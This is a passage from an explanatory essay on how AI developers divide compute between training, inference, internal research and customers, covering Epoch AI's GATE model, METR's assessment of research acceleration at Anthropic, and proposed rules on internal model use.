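where ι is the largest useful increase in inference, 100,000-fold by default. The exponent m is the number of tenfold increases in inference that can replace one tenfold increase in training. GATE sets it at 2, the top of the range in most estimates of this trade-off. Extra inference can therefore stretch a model's reach by a factor of about 316.

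The fraction of the economy's tasks that AI can do is then

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [g − log(T ÷ E)] ÷ g

T is the reach needed to do every task, by default 10³⁶·⁵ operations at 2025 software efficiency. The logarithm is to base 10, and g is the number of tenfold increases between the start of new automation and T, about 5.9. Below that range, f stays at its starting value, f₀, and above it, f is 100%. Within the range, each tenfold increase in the largest run lets AI do another 15% of all tasks. Epoch AI set f₀ at about 10% so that the model's initial spending on inference would match real-world spending.

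The number of AI workers on a task is the inference compute used for it divided by the compute each worker needs. The easiest task takes 10¹⁵ operations per worker per year and the hardest 10²⁴. If a task calls for a training run ten times as large as M, each worker needs 100 times the minimum. A larger run therefore reduces the compute each worker needs for difficult tasks and also makes new tasks possible.

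The table applies these formulas to the default settings. Its last column gives the largest factor by which AI could multiply the economy's labour if AI did its share of tasks in unlimited quantity and all workers moved to the remaining tasks.

| Tasks AI can do | Smallest training run required | Minimum compute per worker on the hardest of them, per year | Limit on total labour |
|---|---|---|---|
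| 30% | 2 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5.8 times |
| 80% | 5 × 10³² | 2 × 10²² | 59 times |
| 100% | 10³⁴ | 10²⁴ | None |

The limits exist because GATE treats tasks as complements, so a surplus of accounting can't make up for a shortage of nursing. Once AI does plenty of each task it can do, more inference adds little until training enables it to do new ones.

### What the planner maximises

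The planner chooses the investments and the compute split to make this total as large as possible:

welfare = sum over all years t of e^(−(β − n) × t) × [c^(1 − η) − 1] ÷ (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, β is the 5% yearly rate at which the planner discounts the future, and n is population growth of 0.25%. The last parameter, η, makes extra consumption worth less to richer people. At its value of 1.45, another dollar is worth 63% less to a household whose consumption has doubled. This gives the planner some reason to consume now if growth will make everyone rich anyway.

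The planner favours training early on because it gives up little by taking compute from inference. While AI can do only 10% of tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise total labour by at most 31%. The largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the world can use about 10²⁸ operations a year for running AI. If the planner used all of that for training, the largest run would grow 200-fold in one year, which is nearly enough to start automating more tasks.

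Early training adds little to the much larger runs that come later. If compute grows tenfold a year and the training share stays constant, the latest year accounts for 90% of the largest run. Early training is valuable mainly because it lets AI perform tasks sooner.

Inference becomes more valuable as that happens. Even after enough training to reduce the compute each AI worker needs to its minimum, the planner could use 10²⁸ operations a year to run 10 trillion workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest. Automating difficult work throughout the economy takes far more inference than the planner can use at the start.

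*GATE* plots the compute split over time but doesn't state the shares in its text. The documentation confirms that training's share falls to zero once AI can do every task, because a larger run would then add nothing. Epoch AI cautions that, in reality, training could still be worthwhile for work beyond human ability.

However, the equations don't imply a steady shift from training to inference. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 80% to 90% raises the limit on total labour from 59 times to about 345 times, because the last tasks hold back everything else. Training could stay very valuable until AI can do nearly every task and then stop abruptly.

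### Investment and growth

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. A year later, actual spending on AI chips and data centres was still approaching 1% of world output. Epoch AI's post announcing the model, *GATE* (2025), gives the default figure as 20% and says compute investment alone may exceed 10%, about 50 times the actual level. The planner spends this money before AI produces much, and diverts part of it from ordinary capital.

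If ordinary investment instead stayed at 27% of output, roughly the world's saving rate, consumption would have to fall from 73% of output to 49%. Potlogea and Ho explain that a planner might accept a sacrifice this large because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so getting AI that could do all their work even slightly sooner would be worth a great deal.

Much of the money goes toward expanding capacity quickly. If the industry were already adding 100% of its capacity each year, spending 50 times as much would raise that only to about 350%. The planner therefore gets far less additional compute than the investment figure suggests.

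Output grows more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and more than 30% a year once it can do roughly 50 to 70%. The default forecast includes growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. They added three complications to see whether growth would slow to a more plausible rate.

The first, a research wedge, represents companies doing too little research because others get much of the benefit. A wedge of 10 barely changed investment in 2025, possibly because it applies to hardware and software research but not to chips or training. Its effect on research may also be small, because if it divides research spending by 10 inside the growth formula, the exponent of 0.14 means the expected rate of progress falls by only 28%.

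The second is doubt about how far automation can go. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it would eventually do them all. Together with the wedge, this cut initial AI investment from 24% of output to about 15%. Once automation passes 30%, the planner is certain that AI will eventually do every task. The most optimistic possibility always turns out to be true in GATE, so doubt can delay automation but not prevent it.

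The third complication stops workers from moving to tasks that AI can't do. With all three complications in the model, output grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and growth still exceeded 30% around full automation. Potlogea and Ho concluded that bottlenecks restrain growth less than they had expected. They also took the investment result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do.

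The growth result has better support than the investment result because it held up under changes that made the planner and the workforce much less flexible. The planner still invests at least 15 times what real companies do, and Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason. Until someone explains that gap, it is weak evidence that companies are making a mistake.

GATE's timing is also unreliable. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried other settings in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. Narrowing the range of compute over which automation happens delayed the surge in output from 2027 to 2028. Growth still reached 10% in 2030 with the highest compute requirement the website allowed, 10⁴¹ operations. Epoch AI presents GATE's numbers as conditional on its assumptions and recommends the model mainly for studying general patterns. It later described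 the method for solving the model as "clunky" and said the added complications can make it especially unstable.

### What the compute split leaves out

GATE's training share leaves out experiments, so it differs from the research share reported for real developers. Experiments are missing because the model's planner pays for software research with money and uses no compute for it. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected to this in a review because he thinks experiments take more compute than training or useful inference. Epoch AI's later estimates for OpenAI support him. Research as a whole took 74% of the company's compute spending in 2024, but training's share would be 21% if only final runs and serving were counted, as in GATE.

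Greenblatt also questioned whether including inference changes the results. The default settings imply that it does. If inference compute did not extend what a model can automate, full automation would require a training run 316 times as large.

The economist Ben Golub, who also reviewed the model, asked for a clearer justification of the trade-off between training and inference. Two of GATE's assumptions favour training. A larger training run never makes a task more expensive, although larger models usually cost more per token. The planner also uses the largest model for everything, even when a smaller one could do the job more cheaply.

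The link between training and automation is an assumption too. Fradkin was willing to believe that GATE's range of compute could be enough for full automation, but not that having the compute guarantees someone will find the right methods. *GATE* acknowledges that its model leaves out data shortages, and that its single measure of effective compute can't distinguish methods that cut costs from those that make new tasks possible.

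It also cites research suggesting that delays in moving data could severely limit training beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Full automation requires a run of 10³⁴ in GATE's units. With software at its ceiling, that is 10³⁰ actual operations, within the range where those delays could matter. The model limits the heat that computing can release but has no separate limit on electricity supply.

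GATE counts physical work such as mining and surgery among the tasks AI can take over, but it doesn't require the planner to build robots for it. It also leaves out laws that reserve some jobs for people. Both omissions make automation too easy. The model also has no technological progress outside AI, which makes growth too slow, and Greenblatt thinks it effectively ignores AI that is much better than people at research. These opposing errors don't necessarily cancel out.

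### How a firm's split would differ

As the comparison with the Feldman–Mahalanobis model suggested, a firm whose competitors copy its results has reason to do less research than a planner would. The earlier example with a fixed fleet of 70 units can illustrate the size of the effect. The last serving unit was worth 60 − S million dollars a year, and the last research unit 50 − 0.5 × R million. Suppose those are the values to society, and that a firm captures all the value of its last serving unit but only half the value of its research. Research may also take sales from rivals, which benefits the firm but not society.

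| Who decides | Value of the last research unit to them | Serving units | Research units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 50 − 0.5 × R | 30 | 40 |
| Firm that captures half the value | 25 − 0.25 × R | 42 | 28 |
| Same firm, taking $15 million from rivals per research unit | 40 − 0.25 × R | 30 | 40 |
| Same firm, taking $25 million from rivals per research unit | 50 − 0.25 × R | 22 | 48 |

Competition can therefore cancel or reverse the effect of copying. Golub likewise suggests that firms in a market where the winner takes nearly everything might overinvest in research to secure a monopoly. Fradkin guessed that firms' failure to capture the benefits matters more than competition between them. Nobody has measured the two effects for AI developers, so even the direction of the difference is uncertain.

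Competing firms also repeat each other's work, whereas GATE's planner puts all training into one run. Benzell would divide the training figures by five to account for the five leading developers. With the same total compute, this would reduce the share of tasks AI could do by about 11 percentage points. He thought this might delay automation by only a year, because training compute grows so fast.

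The planner also doesn't have to fund its spending from sales. GATE has no prices, wages or interest rates, so the planner can put a quarter of the world's output into AI before AI earns anything. A firm that has to cover its costs may need to serve more users than a planner would, even if the firm could capture every benefit of its research.

Neither GATE's planner nor the firm counts the harm that AI research might do. Golub mentions dangerous biological research, loss of control over weapons and political instability, and argues that slowing development could therefore be good for society. If each research unit in the example did $15 million of harm to other people, a planner who counted this harm would use 30 units for research, close to the 28 chosen by the firm that captures half the value.

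## When AI does the research: selling model time or using it internally

In GATE, software research uses no compute. At real developers, AI agents now do part of that research. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, for example by writing code, running it and correcting its mistakes. Agents run on the same chips used to serve customers, so a developer can either sell an hour of model time or use it to improve its next model.

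By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In one of the company's regular tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude made the code about three times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude is still weaker than people at deciding which problems are worth working on. In September, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

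The agents' work used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the July week that the company measured. If research took 60% of all its compute and customers 30%, the agents used about 7% of the total. To double that, Anthropic could take nearly a quarter of the compute that serves customers, or it could take some or all of the chips from other research.

### What a developer gives up

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

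The project cost Anthropic very little if the chips would otherwise have been idle. If customers were waiting for that compute, Anthropic gave up the revenue from serving them, which at a 60% gross margin on inference is $45,000 for $18,000 of compute.

A developer should therefore move a chip from customers to internal research when

value of the added research − running cost > revenue from customers − running cost

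The left side is the chip's shadow value in research, after costs, and the right side is the margin it earns from customers. This applies the earlier rule, that the last chip should be equally valuable in every use, to AI agents. Since the chip costs about the same to run either way, the developer can compare the value of the research directly with the revenue.

The hypothetical developer earns $375 million a year from each of its 40 serving units. If it moves five of them to AI agents for a year, it loses about $1.9 billion in sales. When the units return to customers the next year, the developer breaks even if the agents' work has raised revenue per unit by 12.5% for that year, or by 6.25% if the improvement lasts two years. The developer would lose less by first taking chips from free users or its lowest-paying customers, or by renting more chips.

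A better model gives its developer more reason to use it internally only if its value to the developer's own researchers rises faster than the price customers will pay for it.

### Reasons to keep compute and models inside

The value of internal use could rise very quickly as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic expects that if AI systems become able to design their own successors, the pace of progress will depend on the availability of compute or the discovery of more efficient methods. Moving a chip from serving customers to research would then speed up the development of every later model, while the developer would give up only the chip's usual profit margin.

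Selling a model also helps competitors. They can train on its answers, as Anthropic says MiniMax did, or use it to write code for their own experiments. A developer that waits six months to release its best model can use it to speed up its own research during that time, while competitors can't. The developer may also get more out of the model than a customer would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that AI companies use their models with vastly more compute than the public can.

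According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's IPO filing, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI would build and improve its own successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. This is good evidence that Anthropic's managers put a high value on internal AI research, but much weaker evidence of how the company will divide its chips between research and customers. Warning investors about falling behind doesn't commit Anthropic to serving fewer customers, and it could pursue the plan by buying more compute.

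Safety concerns could also lead developers to keep models for internal use. More than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

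A developer can keep a new model internal and still devote as much compute to customers by serving them an older one. Suppose the invented developer has a new model that would raise revenue per serving unit by 20%. If it keeps the model internal, it gives up $3 billion a year but still has 40 units serving users. It could also use the model to do work for customers without giving them direct access. Mills reports that some people see this as a solution, in which companies sell products for business, science and mathematics but keep their most capable models internal. Those products would also need serving compute. The Axios report is therefore strong evidence about which models customers may get, but it provides almost no evidence about how many chips will serve them.

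### Reasons to keep selling

A developer that sells less model time has less money for chips. This slows the "flywheel" described in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). Anthropic would also have less money for the compute it has already contracted to buy.

A developer that keeps its best model for internal use can also lose revenue to competitors. If Anthropic and OpenAI each have a better model they haven't released, whichever releases first can take the other's customers. If weaker models slowed Anthropic's growth in the third quarter of 2026, selling only a second-best model could also slow growth. The pressure to release would be weaker if every leading developer kept its best model internal, but each would then gain more by being the only one to release.

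More agents also don't help much when something else is slowing the research down. Anthropic found that its staff couldn't review code as fast as Claude produced it, and that the company had far more new ideas and projects than it could pursue. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the research as a whole can't go more than ten times as fast, however many agents do the rest. The developer can partly fix this by having agents review code too, which takes more compute.

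### Agents need experiments too

An agent that designs an experiment needs chips to run it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Greenblatt for how research depends on both:

research progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour includes the work of people and agents. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, doubling experiment compute alone speeds it up by 37%, and doubling both makes progress twice as fast.

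The invented developer has 48 units of research compute outside its final training runs, of which 12 run agents and 36 run experiments. Suppose its human researchers do as much work as another 32 units of agents would, making total labour 44. The split is already the best one, because one more unit would speed up progress equally in either use. The table shows what happens as better models do more work per unit of agent compute.

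| Work per unit of agents | Units for agents | Units for experiments | Research progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 12 | 36 | 1.00 |
| 2 times | 19 | 29 | 1.17 |
| 10 times, best split | 25 | 23 | 2.27 |
| 10 times, too many agents | 40 | 8 | 1.79 |

Agents should never take more than 55% of this compute, however good they get. With 40 units of agents, the developer has more ideas than it has chips to test.

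The shortage of compute for experiments also gives a developer a reason to take chips from customers. If agents do ten times as much work per unit of compute and the developer moves 20 units out of serving, research speed rises by 39%, from 2.27 to 3.16, provided that nearly half of those units go to experiments. But the move also halves the compute available to serve customers.

This formula lets agents make up for any shortage of experiments if there are enough of them, which may be too generous. A more general version measures labour, L, and experiment compute, E, as multiples of their starting amounts:

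research progress = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is close to zero, this gives the same results as before. The further ρ falls below zero, the less one input can replace the other. The next table keeps experiment compute fixed.

| Increase in research labour | Easy to replace experiments (ρ near 0) | Harder (ρ = −0.5) | Very hard (ρ = −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
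| 4 times | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 4.9 | 1.2 |

In 2025, forecasters could choose almost any of these columns. AI 2027 expected a shortage of experiment compute in 2027. Barnett's study of pretraining improvements suggested a weaker limit, concluding that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such discoveries greatly. In 2026, outsiders got their first detailed evidence from inside a leading developer.

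### Faster progress at Anthropic

The testing organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. It studied internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main finding, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

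The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other developers do. Some acceleration is therefore likely, but a doubling is much less certain.

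METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. It also found nothing that would obviously stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check that last finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

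Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of the speed of progress from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about experiment compute, which some economists have made. Those claims correspond to the last column of the table, where progress never exceeds 1.2 times its old speed. Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of experiments will slow progress later. The evidence can't yet settle this because the other two columns differ little when labour has grown fourfold, though they differ greatly when it has grown a hundredfold.

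It is also unclear whether labour has grown enough to explain the doubling. By Greenblatt's formula, it would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said AI had raised their output about fourfold, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt called it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having employees do everything four times as fast. The models have improved since that poll, so a 3.5-fold gain by October is possible.

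Tadepalli argues instead that if AI doubled what each researcher could do, Anthropic would have a strong incentive to double its research compute too, so that it had enough chips to test the new ideas. Progress would then double with only a twofold gain in labour, and labour would account for 55% of the increase. Multiplying that by the 80% that METR attributes to AI gives 44%, less than half of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of compute.

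If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic has been shifting compute towards research, or buying it faster. But the amounts are hard to reconcile with the company's accounts. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, so doubling research compute beyond that trend would have meant taking most of the extra from serving customers. Research already had about 60% of the compute in 2025, and taking all the rest would have increased research compute by only two-thirds. If the research share rose from 60% to 70%, the formula gives a speedup of about 7%. Compute for experiments could have grown more if Anthropic took it from other kinds of research. Still, extra compute probably explains less of the acceleration than Tadepalli suggests.

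METR's findings suggest that a chip used for Anthropic's research is worth more than before, since the same effort now seems to produce more. They don't show whether that value exceeds what a customer would pay, or how many chips Anthropic has moved to research.

Even with plenty of AI agents, a developer might need large experiments to find the most important improvements. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in software efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. A developer can't fully test such changes on small models. Better training data may account for much of the remaining gain, and agents also need compute to generate or clean data.

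### Rules on internal use

Most rules about AI models apply when a company releases a model, so they don't cover research that a model does before it is released or without ever being released. Strict release rules could make internal use more attractive, because a developer that can't sell a model yet can still use it to write code.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would directly restrict how developers use their models internally. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* suggests requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

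The wait would delay the next model by less than its full length, because research would continue with older models. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did, and the wait lasts w days, the delay is

w × (1 − 1/s)

With a model that speeds research by 20%, a 90-day wait sets research back by 15 days. The setback is 45 days if the model doubles the speed and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore has little effect on ordinary improvements and a large effect on the sudden jumps that worry Amodei.

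During the wait, the developer could not use the new model for research, so it would have a reason to use more chips for customers or for experiments designed by people and older agents. A rule that let the developer sell the new model in the meantime would favour serving users. The rule would also need to cover customers who do AI research, or a rival could use the new model for research before the company that built it could.

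Regulators would have to decide what counts as "much stronger", which could be difficult. Anthropic's safety policy already has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If a company and evaluators with access to its data can interpret the same threshold differently, a wait that starts at a similar point will lead to disputes.

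Tadepalli favours restricting research compute instead. This would limit how many experiments agents could run, whichever model they used, while letting developers serve as many customers as they liked. But inspectors would have to tell research jobs from customer jobs on the same chips. Barnett's results also suggest that a cap wouldn't stop many useful discoveries. The cap would constrain research most if agents can't replace large experiments.

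David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that a leading company is seeking rules that protect it from competition. This is partly fair for the required assessments and testing, which take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Anthropic's. It fits the waiting period less well, since a wait would most hurt whichever company had the strongest model and would give followers time to catch up.

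That time is also the basis of a more serious objection. A slowdown that binds only some developers could give the lead to the least cautious, as Anthropic acknowledges. It wants a system in which developers in several countries can verify that the others have slowed down too, and warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Internal use may be even harder to detect, because agents writing code look much like any other inference and outsiders have no product to examine. Amodei's proposal depends on evaluators inside the companies because they could check the job records. Anthropic has said it will admit such evaluators, but by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it will adopt the rest of the plan only if the whole industry does.
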